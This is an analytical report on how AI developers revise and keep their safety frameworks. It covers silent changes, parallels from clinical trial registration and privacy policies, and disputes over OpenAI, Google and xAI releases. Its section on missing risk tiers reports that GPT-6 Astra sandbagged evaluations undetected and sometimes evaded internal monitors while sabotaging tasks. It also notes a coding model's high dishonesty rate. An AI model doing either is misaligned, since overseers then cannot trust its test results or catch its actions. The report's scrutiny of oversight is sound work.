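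Anthropic (2026) explained the most important change openly and at length. It was separating its own plans from its recommendations for the industry because it thought it could not meet the most demanding standards alone. Zhu therefore coded the loss of the pause commitment as announced. Version 2.2 had also required a full assessment whenever a model became notably better on risk-related tests, defined as a fourfold increase in effective computing power. Anthropic announced the new schedule of risk reports but did not mention dropping this requirement. It also did not mention removing a promise to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards, or moving its security audit commitments to a separate compliance document.

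Anthropic has published a redline, a copy of the policy with every insertion and deletion marked, for five other revisions but not for version 3.0. Anthropic (2026) calls this version a "comprehensive rewrite", and a redline of a rewrite might have been nearly unreadable. Still, Anthropic promises in version 3.0 to record the differences from the previous draft in its changelog. It kept that promise only if a summary of the main themes is enough.

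Weaker wording does not always mean weaker practice. Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic did not lower any safeguard already in place. They also note that a footnote in the old policy let the company lower its safeguards if a competitor reached the same threshold without equivalent safeguards, so its promise to pause was never unconditional. They disliked the revision at first but came to see it more favourably, partly because they prefer honest commitments to ones a company won't follow. Zhu's method can detect weaker wording, but it can't show whether Anthropic would have acted on the stronger wording.

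### How much developers announced

In the main analysis, Zhu traced 12 revisions containing 710 commitments. Four of the revisions were by xAI, which published no account of its changes. The table lists the other eight.

| Revision | Material changes | Announced | Partly announced | Silent | Strict rate | Lenient rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Anthropic, 1.0 to 2.0** | 79 | 35 | 32 | 12 | 56% | 15% |
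| **Anthropic, 2.2 to 3.0** | 86 | 28 | 31 | 27 | 67% | 31% |
| **OpenAI, beta to 2** | 42 | 18 | 14 | 10 | 57% | 24% |
| **Google DeepMind, 2.0 to 3.0** | 32 | 8 | 11 | 13 | 75% | 41% |
| **Google DeepMind, 3.0 to 3.1** | 27 | 14 | 10 | 3 | 48% | 11% |
| **Meta, 1.1 to 2** | 81 | 27 | 20 | 34 | 67% | 42% |
| **Microsoft, 1 to 2026** | 21 | 3 | 5 | 13 | 86% | 62% |
| **Naver, 2024 to 2.0** | 24 | 7 | 11 | 6 | 71% | 25% |
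| **All eight** | 392 | 140 | 134 | 118 | 64% | 30% |

A reader who relied on the developers' accounts would therefore have missed or only partly understood 64% of the changes, and would have had no hint of 30%. These figures depend on how finely the text is divided, because one changelog line can cover several commitments. When Zhu counted changed sections instead of commitments, the rates fell to 49% and 20%. The 64% and 30% figures also exclude xAI, which explained the least. If all 88 of its material changes counted as silent, the figures would rise to 71% and 43%.

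Longer explanations did not help much. Anthropic's explanation of version 3.0 was by far the longest, at more than 14,000 words, but still left 58 of the 86 changes unclear. Developers that published more separate items tended to have lower strict rates, but eight revisions are too few to be sure. Revisions with an itemised changelog had a strict rate of 61%, against 70% for those with a narrative explanation, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

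Zhu assigns a rate of zero to any revision with a redline, because a redline displays every change. The zero follows from this definition, so it is not evidence of how well redlines inform people. A redline does not distinguish important edits from trivial ones or show whether they loosen a promise. To test the idea, Zhu traced one redlined revision, Anthropic's update from version 3.0 to 3.1. The redline marked all five material changes, while Anthropic's written summaries left two unclear. Zhu argues that the law should require developers to list each material change and its direction.

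Zhu also split the eight revisions at 1 January 2026, when SB 53 took effect. The strict rate was 60% for the three earlier revisions and 67% for the five later ones. This doesn't show that the law failed or made developers less open, because the two groups contain different companies. OpenAI appears only in the first, and Meta, Microsoft and Naver only in the second. Of the two companies in both groups, Anthropic's rate rose from 56% to 67% and Google DeepMind's fell from 75% to 48%. The law also requires only a justification, so a developer could comply fully without lowering its silent revision rate.

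### Which way the promises moved

Of the 306 material changes to existing commitments, 230 (75%) weakened a commitment, removed it or moved it. The share stays between 67% and 78% when any one developer is left out. Zhu counts a change that strengthens a commitment in one way and weakens it in another as weakening. Without these mixed cases, the share is 70%.

Some of these changes made a promise much harder to check. Google DeepMind had defined one threshold as AI progress accelerating substantially, "(e.g. 2x) from 2020–2024 rates". Version 3.0 replaced that phrase with "from historical rates". Google DeepMind's announcement described the definitions as "sharpened".

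But the 75% leaves out 173 new commitments, 57 of them in Meta's 2026 revision, so it does not show that frameworks became weaker overall. Subtracting one count from the other would not help either, because a promise to pause training may matter more than a dozen promises about meetings.

Developers were also less clear about changes that weakened their promises than about changes that strengthened them. Under the strict standard, 70% of weakenings were silent (130 of 187), against 52% of strengthenings (28 of 54). Weakenings were silent more often in seven of the eight revisions. But there were few strengthenings, and one revision accounts for much of the gap. In Google DeepMind's update from version 3.0 to 3.1, all six weakenings were silent, but only two of the ten strengthenings were. Without that revision, the figures are 69% and 59%. Under the lenient standard, the gap nearly disappears,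 at 33% and 30%. So developers seem to have mentioned both kinds of change about equally often, but described the weakenings more vaguely.

Zhu considers two explanations. The first comes from the sociologist Diane Vaughan's study of the decision to launch the space shuttle *Challenger*, which described how specialisation can prevent anyone in an organisation from seeing the whole picture. In that case, whoever writes a changelog might overlook many changes, but should miss those that strengthen the policy as often as those that weaken it. The second is decoupling, where an organisation keeps up a formal policy partly for outsiders and so has a reason to advertise what it adds and say less about what it loosens. Zhu thinks the uneven results fit decoupling better.

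Zhu also acknowledges an innocent explanation, which is that the people who write changelogs may simply be enthusiastic about the new measures they have worked on. Meyer and Rowan define decoupling as a gap between policy and daily practice, and Zhu's data contain only policies and descriptions of policies. The results are consistent with decoupling, but testing for it would require finding out what the developers did.

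### How far to trust the coding

Zhu was the only human coder. A version of Claude coded the changes first, following Zhu's written rules, and Zhu reviewed the doubtful cases. Two other Claude models coded a sample of 50 commitments as a check. Agreement between them and Zhu was very high on whether a change was material and whether it weakened a commitment. It was much lower on whether the developer had announced the change fully, partly or not at all. On that question, Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance agreement, was about 0.6, below the usual minimum of 0.667 for even tentative conclusions.

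The disagreements were mostly about whether a change was announced or only partly announced. The strict rate was still fairly stable, at 52% and 55% on the sample using the two models' codes and 58% using Zhu's. The lenient rate fell from 53% before Zhu re-examined the disputed cases to 30% in the final version, mainly because many changes were recoded from silent to partly announced.

Models from one company can also agree because they make the same mistakes, and here they were judging their own maker along with its competitors. Zhu wrote the rules, had a hypothesis about the result and settled the disputes. Human coders could repeat the work, since Zhu has published the texts, the codes and the coding instructions.

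### Privacy policies before and after a new law

Zhu had no other kind of document to compare the frameworks with, so it's unclear whether 64% is unusually high. Studies of privacy policies don't provide a comparison because they measure changes in the text, not whether companies announced them. But they cover thousands of documents and a clear legal turning point in May 2018, when the EU began enforcing its General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR).

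The largest of these studies, *Privacy Policies over Time* (Amos, Acar and colleagues, 2020), collected 1,071,488 archived policies from more than 130,000 websites, taking at most one copy of each every six months. The median policy grew from 876 words in early 2009 to 1,522 in late 2019. Updates spiked in the first half of 2018, when policies that used the GDPR's vocabulary grew by an average of 136 lines from one copy to the next, compared with 15 for the others. This is good evidence that the GDPR changed the policies.

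*The Privacy Policy Landscape After the GDPR* (Linden, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2018) compared two versions of each of 6,278 privacy policies, one from before the law and one from after it. The average policy became 35% longer on websites popular in the EU and 25% longer in a worldwide sample. Linden and colleagues then used software to check whether each policy had gained or lost any of seven items from a British regulator's guide to the law. On average, 15% of policies in the EU group gained a given item and 10% lost it. The newer version described data practices more specifically in 25% of policies and less specifically in 23%.

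The item policies lost most often was a commitment to tell users about changes, which nearly 12% had before the GDPR but not afterwards. OnlyFans, for example, had promised to notify users of material changes in how it treated their personal information, but Linden and colleagues found no similar statement in its later policy.

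## What clinical trial registration shows about promises fixed in advance

Zhu had to piece together what AI developers promised from archived web pages. In medicine, the sponsor of a clinical trial (the company, university or agency responsible for it) is supposed to record its plan in a public register before the first patient joins. The register dates every entry and keeps earlier versions when a sponsor edits one. Researchers have compared these entries with published results since the 2000s, so there is good evidence of how often sponsors keep promises they cannot change without leaving a record, and of what happens when they break them.

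### How registration works

A trial usually measures many things, and its sponsor names one or two of them as primary outcomes, the results by which it will judge the treatment. For a heart drug, the primary outcome might be deaths within two years, while hospital admissions and blood pressure would be secondary outcomes. The distinction matters because of chance. Suppose a drug does nothing and a trial measures ten unrelated outcomes, each with the usual 5% risk of a false positive. The probability that at least one of them appears to show an effect is:

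1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 40%

Researchers who choose their main outcome after seeing the data could often make a useless drug look effective. Registering the main outcome in advance doesn't prevent this, but it allows others to notice. If the register entry lists deaths within two years as the main outcome and the paper highlights hospital admissions, a reader who compares the two will see the change. Changing the planned outcomes without saying so is called outcome switching. Researchers sometimes have good reasons to change an outcome, and CONSORT, the standard guideline for reporting trials, allows it as long as the paper reports and explains the change.

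The US register ClinicalTrials.gov opened in 2000. In 2005, the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, whose members include the leading general medical journals, began requiring investigators to register a trial before enrolling patients if they wanted to publish it in a member journal. A 2007 US law requires sponsors to register many trials of drugs and medical devices, and to post results within a year of the last measurement of the primary outcome. A regulation that took effect in January 2017 spelled out which trials the law covers. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can fine a sponsor up to $15,107 for each day of delay, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *FDA Sends Notices to More Than 2,200 Sponsors* (2026).

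### How often the paper departs from the plan

Sylvain Mathieu and colleagues (2009) looked for register entries for 323 trials in cardiology, rheumatology and gastroenterology, all from leading journals and indexed in 2008. Investigators had registered only 147 (46%) before the trial ended and with a clearly stated primary outcome, both of which a proper check requires. They had not registered another 89 at all, and had registered 45 only after finishing. Most of the remaining entries gave no clear primary outcome. Some of these trials may have begun before the journals' 2005 rule.

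Mathieu and colleagues could compare the registered and published primary outcomes of 147 trials, and the two differed in 46 (31%). They could tell how the change had affected the result in only 23 of these, and in 19 it favoured a statistically significant finding. We would expect this if researchers switch towards results that look better, although 23 trials is a small number.

Later studies have found similar rates. *Comparison of registered and published outcomes in randomized controlled trials* (Jones, Keil and colleagues, 2015) reviewed 27 such studies and found that a median of 31% of trials had a primary-outcome discrepancy. *Discrepancies between pre-specified and reported primary outcomes* (2024) found one in 27% of 285 gastroenterology and hepatology trials. Vague entries have also persisted. *Adherence to the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors' (ICMJE) prospective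 registration* reports that 13% of 413 trials had registered a primary outcome too loosely for anyone to compare it with the paper, so readers could not tell whether it had been switched, even though the sponsors had followed the registration rule.

### An example from a hepatitis C trial

Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019), in *COMPare*, checked all 67 trials that five leading medical journals published over six weeks in late 2015. For each trial, they found the last plan dated before the trial began, using the full protocol if it was public and the register entry if it wasn't. They looked for every planned outcome in the trial's paper and its appendices. If the paper declared a change to an outcome, they counted that outcome as correctly reported.

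One of the 67 was a trial of sofosbuvir–velpatasvir, a drug combination for hepatitis C, published in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The table shows four of its registered outcomes.

| Registered outcome | What the paper reported |
|---|---|
| Side effects that made patients stop treatment (a primary outcome) | 1 of 624 patients, presented as a secondary outcome |
| Whether the virus was still undetectable four weeks after treatment ended | Nothing for that date, only virus levels in the fourth week of the 12-week treatment |
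| Share of patients with too little virus to measure during treatment, up to week 8 | Results for weeks 2 and 4 only |
| Change in the amount of virus since the start | The average at the start, but no later average |

Nothing here suggests that the authors were hiding a failure, since only one patient stopped treatment because of side effects. But readers can no longer tell whether the missing measurements were unremarkable or awkward. Changing the date also matters because a result may look good in week 4 and fade by week 8, which lets authors choose the result they prefer.

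The journal's editors disputed this assessment in a document they gave to reporters, listing six supposed errors. Goldacre and colleagues found that the editors were wrong on all six. On the second outcome in the table, for example, the editors had confused the fourth week of treatment with the fourth week after it. So even with both documents available, comparing them correctly takes some expertise, and it took the COMPare team between one and seven hours per trial.

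### How the journals answered

Across the 67 trials, the papers correctly reported 76% of the planned primary outcomes and 55% of the secondary ones. They also added 365 outcomes without identifying them as new, more than five per trial. Goldacre and colleagues found at least one undeclared discrepancy in 58 trials (87%), but that figure includes minor changes to secondary outcomes. A more serious problem, omitting a planned primary outcome altogether, affected 19% of trials.

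The project team sent the journals a correction letter for each of the 58 trials, and the journals published 23. The *New England Journal of Medicine* and *JAMA* published none. *The Lancet* printed 16 of 20, after an average delay of 150 days. The *BMJ* and *Annals of Internal Medicine* posted all the letters they received online. The *Annals* editors also published a critique of the project and declined to print the team's response. Only the *BMJ* issued a formal correction about outcomes, for one trial.

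CONSORT listed all five journals as endorsers. Yet the *New England Journal of Medicine* told the team that "we do not, and never have, required authors to comply with CONSORT." It and *JAMA* said they lacked the space to report every planned outcome, although their papers included unplanned ones. The *New England Journal of Medicine* also argued that any interested reader could compare the documents.

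The editors' letters are more direct evidence of decoupling than Zhu's comparison of AI frameworks, because several editors say in the letters that their practice differs from a standard their journals publicly endorse.

The *Annals* editors' stronger argument was that register entries are often vague or out of date and the protocol is a better guide to the plan. Goldacre and colleagues did find one trial with three different plans from the same period, two in registers and one in a protocol. But none of the five *Annals* trials had a public protocol from before the trial, so outsiders had to rely on the register. *Annals* later began requiring authors to submit protocols for publication, and told journalists it had planned this before the dispute.

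Goldacre and colleagues judged the replies to their own letters, so they were assessing a dispute they were part of. But they published their coding of every outcome, and trial authors and editors had good reason to look for mistakes. By the team's count, this scrutiny revealed two errors among 756 discrepancies.

### Results that the law requires

A registered plan is of little use for checking a trial if the results never appear. DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre (2020), in *Compliance with Legal Requirement to Report Clinical Trial Results on ClinicalTrials.Gov*, downloaded the whole register and identified 4,209 trials whose results were legally due by 16 September 2019. They could do this because the American trial regulation mostly uses public data fields, which sponsors must fill in, to determine which trials it covers. They left out trials whose coverage depended on a confidential field.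 Outsiders could not draw up such a list for New York City's law on hiring tools.

Sponsors had posted results on time for 1,722 of the trials (40.9%) and had posted them at some point for 2,686 (63.8%). The US government's own trials had the lowest on-time rate, 31.4%. The overall on-time rate had been flat since July 2018.

The legal deadline seems to have influenced behaviour. Submissions rose sharply as the one-year mark approached, particularly from companies, and it is hard to think of another reason for this. But companies that missed the deadline were more likely than other sponsors to leave the trial unreported.

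Results posted on ClinicalTrials.gov also don't always match the published paper. *Consistency of trial reporting between ClinicalTrials.gov and corresponding publications* (Talebi, Redberg and Ross, 2020) found at least one discrepancy in 74% of the late-stage trials it examined.

The FDA (2026) announced the newest official figure in April. In its internal analysis, 29.6% of the trials that the law very probably covers and whose deadline has passed have no results on the register. DeVito and colleagues' equivalent figure was 36%. Compliance may have improved somewhat, but the two analyses selected trials differently, and the FDA did not say how many sponsors had reported on time.

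DeVito and colleagues estimated that the FDA could have collected more than $4 billion in fines by September 2019, but they found no record of any. In July 2026, the FDA's *ClinicalTrials.gov* enforcement page listed eight formal notices of noncompliance since 2021 and still no fines.

When a campaign group petitioned for tougher enforcement, the FDA (2024) replied that it prefers voluntary compliance. Staff have to read confidential files to confirm that the law covers a trial, and a fine requires evidence, witnesses and a hearing, with several rounds of appeal. It also said that more than 430 inspections found few violations. This is hard to reconcile with its later figure of 29.6%, unless it inspected an unusually careful group of sponsors. The notices may work well, since the FDA had resolved all five cases in which it had sent one by December 2023.

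The agency has since become more active. On 30 March 2026 it sent reminders to more than 2,200 companies and researchers, and *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data* (Russo, 2026) reports that it sent noncompliance letters to two more companies in October. The campaign group UAEM has also sent reminders. According to its *FDAAA 801 Compliance Outreach and Impact Analysis* (2026), compliance at 39 sponsors it had contacted rose by an average of 2.17% in about three months. The analysis gives no figure for sponsors that UAEM had not contacted, so the rise might have happened anyway.

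Sponsors behaved quite differently in trials that supported an application to sell a drug. *Registration, results reporting, and publication bias of clinical trials supporting FDA approval* (Zou, Becker and colleagues, 2018) examines the trials behind approvals of drugs for neurological and psychiatric conditions. Sponsors had posted results for all 41 trials that the 2007 law covered, but for only 10 of the 101 that it did not. Of the 29 trials without a positive result that the law did not cover, 10 remained unpublished and 7 were published with a misleading interpretation. Of the six that it did cover, all were published, one with a misleading interpretation. The journals' registration rule was introduced in the same period and may explain some of the difference.

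Leverage probably explains the difference between these trials and the rest. A company needs the FDA's approval to sell a drug, so it has a strong reason to keep its paperwork in order. Journals had similar leverage over registration because they could reject unregistered trials. They rarely used it against authors who registered one outcome and published another, and authors still do this.

### Whether registration changed the results

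So far the evidence mostly concerns adherence. Kaplan and Irvin (2015) tried to look at the effect of registration in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, which covers 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for cardiovascular disease, all funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) showed a significant benefit on the primary outcome, compared with 2 of the 25 (8%) published later. Investigators had registered all of the later trials before publication and none of the earlier ones.

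A gap this large would be very unlikely to arise by chance (p = 0.0005). But every later trial was registered and no earlier one was, so anything else that changed around 2000 could be responsible. Kaplan and Irvin found that the two groups used placebos about equally often (60% and 64%), so tougher comparison treatments do not explain the decline. Industry had some involvement in 92% of the later trials, which should have favoured positive results. Kaplan and Irvin could not rule out that ordinary medical care had improved, leaving new treatments less to add, or that the institute's closer involvement in trial design had made a difference. They say they cannot claim that registration caused the decline.

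According to their lists of trials, 18 of the 25 later trials began before 2000, when ClinicalTrials.gov opened, so the investigators cannot have registered them there before starting. Registration may still have constrained how they wrote up the results, but it cannot have influenced how they designed the trials.

The choice of target explains little of why the early trials showed a benefit more often. More of them did measure intermediate signs such as blood pressure or the width of an artery (roughly 16 of 30, against 4 of 25 later trials). But among the trials that counted illness or death, about 7 of 14 early ones showed a benefit and only 1 of 21 later ones did. The choice of treatment may explain more, since five of the 25 later trials tested oestrogen, which proved disappointing.

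Registration is also unlikely to explain the whole decline. If the true success rate had always been 8%, only two or three of the 30 early trials would have succeeded, and selective reporting would have to explain the other 14 or 15 of the 17 successes. That is hard to believe, because the early successes include beta-blockers after a heart attack and drug treatment for high blood pressure, which became standard care. Patients in later trials would often have been taking such drugs already, which supports improved care as an explanation.

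The best evidence that registration had an effect comes from the later trials. In 12 of the 25, investigators found a significant benefit on some cardiovascular measure other than the primary outcome. If they had been free to choose their main outcome afterwards, nearly half of the trials could have reported a success, which is close to the early rate. This doesn't show that earlier investigators did switch outcomes. Checking that would require comparing the early trials' original protocols with their papers. Registration probably explains part of the decline, but we can't tell from these 55 trials how much.

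Anne Scheel, Mitchell Schijen and Daniël Lakens studied a stricter arrangement in *An Excess of Positive Results* (2021). Some psychology journals offer "registered reports", which they accept after reviewing the research question and methods, before the researchers know the results. The journal can't reject a study because its findings are dull, and the researchers gain much less by departing from their plan. Scheel and colleagues compared 71 registered reports with a random sample of 152 ordinary psychology papers. The results supported the first hypothesis in 44% of the registered reports and 96% of the ordinary papers.

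Both kinds of paper are recent, so the comparison largely avoids confusion with other changes over time. But researchers choose the format, and they may choose it when they doubt a hypothesis. Many of the registered reports also repeated earlier studies, which researchers often do because they suspect the original finding was wrong. Still, to reach 96% honestly, psychologists would have to be right almost every time and run studies large enough to show it, so part of the gap is probably due to selective reporting and publication. Accepting a paper before its results are known removes the journals' preference for positive findings, which a register entry alone would not do.

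### A registered evaluation plan for an AI model

An AI developer could register its safety tests in a similar way, by filing a plan before it tests a new model in a register that keeps every version of the plan. The developer would have to identify which version of the model it will test, since it could otherwise test several during training and report the most reassuring one. For each risk, it would specify the test, the number of attempts, the tools and prompting the model will receive (without good ones, the model may look less capable than it is), the main measure, and the score that counts as reaching the capability threshold. It would also state what it will do if the model reaches that score, and when it will publish the result. It would have to list any tests it had already run, because a plan written after a few trial runs is like a medical trial registered halfway through. Publishing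 some details could help attackers or let the test questions leak into training data, so the developer could deposit those parts confidentially and publish a cryptographic hash of them, a short code calculated from the text that would no longer match if anyone altered a word. Outsiders could then compare the plan with the system card, and an auditor or regulator would need the power to demand an explanation or delay the release if the two did not match.

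## Checking each model release against the developer's own framework

AI developers don't have to register their tests in advance, but the promises in their safety frameworks can serve a similar purpose, because an outsider can compare them with the system card for each new model. The Midas Project, a non-profit that monitors AI companies, has used such comparisons to accuse several developers of breaking their own rules.

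### The procedure

For each release, the checker takes five steps:

1. Find the version of the framework in force on the release date.
2. Rewrite each promise as a condition with a trigger, a required action and a deadline.
3. Search the system card for evidence that the model set off the trigger and that the developer took the action. Drop any condition that the model did not trigger.
4. Mark each remaining condition as met, unmet or undeterminable, and record the passage that supports the mark.
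5. Send the marks to the developer and publish its reply beside them.

The "undeterminable" mark keeps the checker from treating a gap in the card as a breach. Most disputes arise at the second step, where the checker decides what a promise means.

### GPT-5.3-Codex

When OpenAI released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026, it treated the model as its first with High capability in cybersecurity (*GPT-5.3-Codex System Card*, 2026). OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model was that capable. But it could not rule out that level of capability, because the model had passed the preset thresholds on all three hacking tests and had succeeded in 80% of the simulated network attacks, compared with 53% for its predecessor.

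The High rating triggered several conditions in OpenAI's safety framework, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025). The condition that caused the dispute requires "safeguards meeting High standard against misalignment" for "large-scale internal deployment" and refers to an appendix that describes those safeguards.

Misalignment here means that the model itself acts against its developer's intentions, rather than a user misusing it. The clause is in a table, next to a column that describes the risks of a High rating. One risk is that automated hacking could give attackers an advantage over defenders. The other is that models could get around OpenAI's own sandboxes and monitoring, and its description begins "In conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability". Long-range autonomy is the ability to carry out a long series of actions, such as a whole cyberattack, without human direction.

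The table applies the procedure to this release.

| Condition | What OpenAI reported in the card | Mark |
|---|---|---|
| **Security controls that meet the High standard** | A general paragraph on access controls, hardening and monitoring | Undeterminable |
| **Safeguards against misuse before external release** | Trained refusals, automated monitoring, account bans and identity checks | Met, in OpenAI's own judgement |
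| **Safeguards against misalignment for large-scale internal use** | Monitoring that OpenAI called inadequate for a formal report on safeguards | Disputed |
| **Contributions to better cyberdefence** | Free use of a security tool for some open-source projects, among other measures | Met |
| **Publication of test results and the reasons for release** | Results in all three risk categories that OpenAI tracks | Met |

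The framework lists specific security practices, such as regular outside audits and approval of critical changes by more than one person. The card's paragraph doesn't show whether OpenAI followed them for this model. It refers to the weights behind ChatGPT agent, a product from July 2025, so OpenAI may have copied it from an older card.

The mark for misuse depends on OpenAI's judgement because the framework requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk but sets no numerical threshold. OpenAI's testers spent 1,375 hours attacking one of the safeguards, an automated filter, and found six techniques that each defeated it on all six sample requests. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, developed a similar technique in about ten hours. OpenAI decided that these results should not block the release, partly because it could still detect and ban anyone using such techniques.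 An outsider can confirm that OpenAI made this judgement but can't tell whether it was right.

### Two readings of one clause

The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without the required misalignment safeguards, and so had broken California's SB 53, which obliges large developers to follow their own frameworks. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*, reported that OpenAI was "confident" it had complied. The company called its framework's wording ambiguous and said the safeguards were necessary only when high cyber capability occurred together with long-range autonomy, an interpretation it had already given in the model's system card. According to OpenAI's indirect tests and the judgement of its internal experts, GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown such autonomy.

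The safeguard's wording supports the Midas Project because it does not mention autonomy. In a separate table of the framework, which covers capabilities OpenAI is still researching, OpenAI lists a misalignment report under long-range autonomy as a possible response for models rated High in any category. If that entry already covers autonomous models, the cybersecurity clause would add little unless it applied to other models too. Nathan Calvin, the general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, read the documents and wrote that "it doesn't look ambiguous to me."

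OpenAI's reading also has support in the text. Under the framework, staff choose safeguards by first identifying how the listed risks could plausibly arise. Misalignment safeguards most obviously address the listed risk that depends on autonomy. A model without autonomy would not pose that risk, so requiring those safeguards for it would be odd.

One outside reader interpreted the clause in April 2025, before anyone had a stake in this dispute. The LessWrong post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* summarised the new rules and listed misalignment safeguards among the consequences of a High cyber rating. It did not make the safeguards depend on autonomy, but it included the word "probably".

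The choice of reading may matter less than it seems, because the appendix that the clause cites lists "Lack of Autonomous Capability" as one way to show that a model is safe enough. Even if the clause applied to every model rated High, OpenAI could have satisfied it by showing that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked autonomy. The appendix suggests evaluations of long-range autonomy as evidence, but OpenAI admitted in the card that it had no robust ones and had relied on substitutes such as TerminalBench, a test of work on a computer's command line. The Midas Project pointed out that OpenAI's previous, less advanced model already led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. On both readings, OpenAI's position depends on whether its substitute tests and expert judgement were good enough, and the framework has no rule for deciding that.

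No public body has settled the question. The California Attorney General's office told Nolan it could not confirm or deny an investigation. The state's November 2026 lawsuit, *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, concerns the later attack on Hugging Face, and its caption cites unfair-competition and nuisance law.

OpenAI promised to make its intended meaning explicit in a future version. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported in August that the company was revising the framework. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published in September, states that the framework required internal safeguards for the new model because of its cyber capabilities and ability to act autonomously. The clause therefore applied to Astra on both readings. OpenAI said that it monitors all the model's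 tool use, with alerts to staff who can stop it, and that it had paused workloads that did not yet comply. So some internal work with Astra-based models had evidently begun without the full safeguards. Whether that broke the clause depends on when the work started and whether it was "large-scale", a term the framework does not define.

### The missing risk tiers

In May 2026, OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet its obligations under California's law and the EU's Code of Practice. It covers cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation, and loss of control, in which people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model.

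In September, Forlini (2026) reported new allegations against OpenAI in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*. The Midas Project said OpenAI had broken SB 53 at least three times that year, including by failing to publish a required assessment of loss of control. According to the article, OpenAI had committed to giving each new model a risk tier from one to three in every category, with different safeguards for each tier, but had published no tiers in the cards for the GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra.

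OpenAI's promises are weaker than this description. The company wrote that it estimates risks using tiers "where appropriate and practicable". It defined no tiers for harmful manipulation, and it called its tiers for loss of control exploratory, except those for AI self-improvement. Its tables describe what a model in each tier can do, but they don't attach safeguards to the tiers. OpenAI said it would release details of its assessments "in system cards or in other reporting", which is not a promise to publish a tier. A checker who finds no tier in a card should therefore mark the condition as undeterminable, at least until they have looked for the assessment elsewhere. Publishing no assessment of a whole category would be much closer to a breach, because SB 53 requires a summary of the catastrophic risk assessment with each new model.

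Readers lose little without the tiers for cyberattacks and biological weapons. Tier 3 for cyberattacks has almost the same definition as Critical in the *Preparedness Framework*, and OpenAI rated Astra Critical. The upper tiers for biological and chemical weapons also match the framework's High and Critical levels.

The *Preparedness Framework* has no category for loss of control, as the Midas Project pointed out. According to the Astra card, when testers told the model to evade monitoring, it could deliberately do badly on evaluations without being detected, and it sometimes got past OpenAI's internal monitors while sabotaging tasks. One requirement for Tier 2 is that a model can "reliably evade detection across a variety of evaluation methods". An outsider can't tell whether "sometimes" in the card amounts to "reliably" in the requirement. OpenAI is in a better position to decide this,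 so readers lose useful information because it didn't publish a tier.

OpenAI told Fortune that it was confident in its compliance, that the *Preparedness Framework* remained the foundation of its approach, and that the newer document explained how its practices fit legal requirements. It did not explain in its reply why the cards contain no tiers.

### Gemini's Deep Think and xAI's limit on dishonesty

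In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, Gallagher also set out the Midas Project's case against other developers. On 12 February 2026, Google updated Deep Think, a Gemini 3 mode for hard reasoning problems. The new version scored 84.6% on the ARC-AGI-2 reasoning benchmark, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. According to Gallagher, Google commits in its framework to new evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance."

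The Midas Project asked Google whether it had published new risk evaluations. A spokesperson said that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro and that the existing evaluations applied. Asked a follow-up question, Google added that it had run additional safety evaluations and that these confirmed the model was safe to launch. A week later, it released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card. Gallagher infers that Deep Think had been running on Gemini 3.1 Pro all along, and that users therefore had access to an unannounced frontier model for a week.

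The passage that Gallagher quotes requires Google to evaluate the model but contains nothing about publishing the results. If Google ran the additional tests, it kept this promise, though nobody outside can confirm that it ran them or what they covered. We also can't tell whether the condition for requiring an evaluation was met. Deep Think is a special mode, so the fairest comparison is with the previous version of Deep Think, and Gallagher doesn't give its score. Google's two answers are still hard to reconcile, because the first implied that no new evaluation was necessary.

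The case against xAI is much simpler, since its framework set a numerical limit. In August 2025, xAI set a limit of 50% on how often a model could lie on the MASK benchmark, which tests whether a model contradicts its own beliefs under pressure. A week later, it released Grok Code Fast 1, a coding model, with a reported rate of 71.9%. xAI said the limit did not apply to a model designed for coding. Gallagher replies that dishonesty may be more dangerous in a coding model, which acts on a computer as well as answering questions.

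That is a good argument for including coding models in the limit, but the checker needs to know whether xAI did. Gallagher cites xAI's explanation for the release but no exemption in the framework. Unless the framework had one, xAI did not meet the condition, and this is the clearest breach among the Midas Project's cases. xAI later released Grok 4.1 Thinking at 49%. Gallagher calls this an "honesty rate", but it must be the rate of dishonesty, because a model that was honest only 49% of the time would not be safely under the limit. A result one point below the limit might mean that the limit influenced how xAI trained the model or that xAI tuned the model to this test, or it might be a coincidence.

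Nobody could run the same check on a new model today, because xAI has since dropped the number, as Zhu found.

### A detailed policy and a thinner legal one

Before California's SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework for the law, alongside its voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy. Gallagher describes the compliance document as significantly thinner, with risk tiers but no binding safeguards attached to them. In May 2026, OpenAI similarly designated the *Frontier Governance Framework* as its framework under SB 53 and kept using the *Preparedness Framework*.

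OpenAI's two documents differ enough that the choice between them matters. The *Preparedness Framework* attaches specific requirements to each threshold, including the halt to development at Critical. The *Frontier Governance Framework* does not require a halt at the equivalent tier. Instead, OpenAI commits to implement "appropriate safety mitigations" and not to deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels, and it decides what is appropriate and acceptable. This framework also has no counterpart to the disputed clause about misalignment safeguards.

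The newer document is broader in some respects. It adds harmful manipulation and most aspects of loss of control, and it commits OpenAI to publishing a changelog within 30 days of a material update. OpenAI says it has two documents because it wants the *Preparedness Framework* to advance the science of managing severe risks and to cover practices that go beyond the law, with its own definitions. A company that could be penalized for breaking any part of an experimental policy would probably write a more cautious one, so the separation may allow the *Preparedness Framework* to stay more ambitious.

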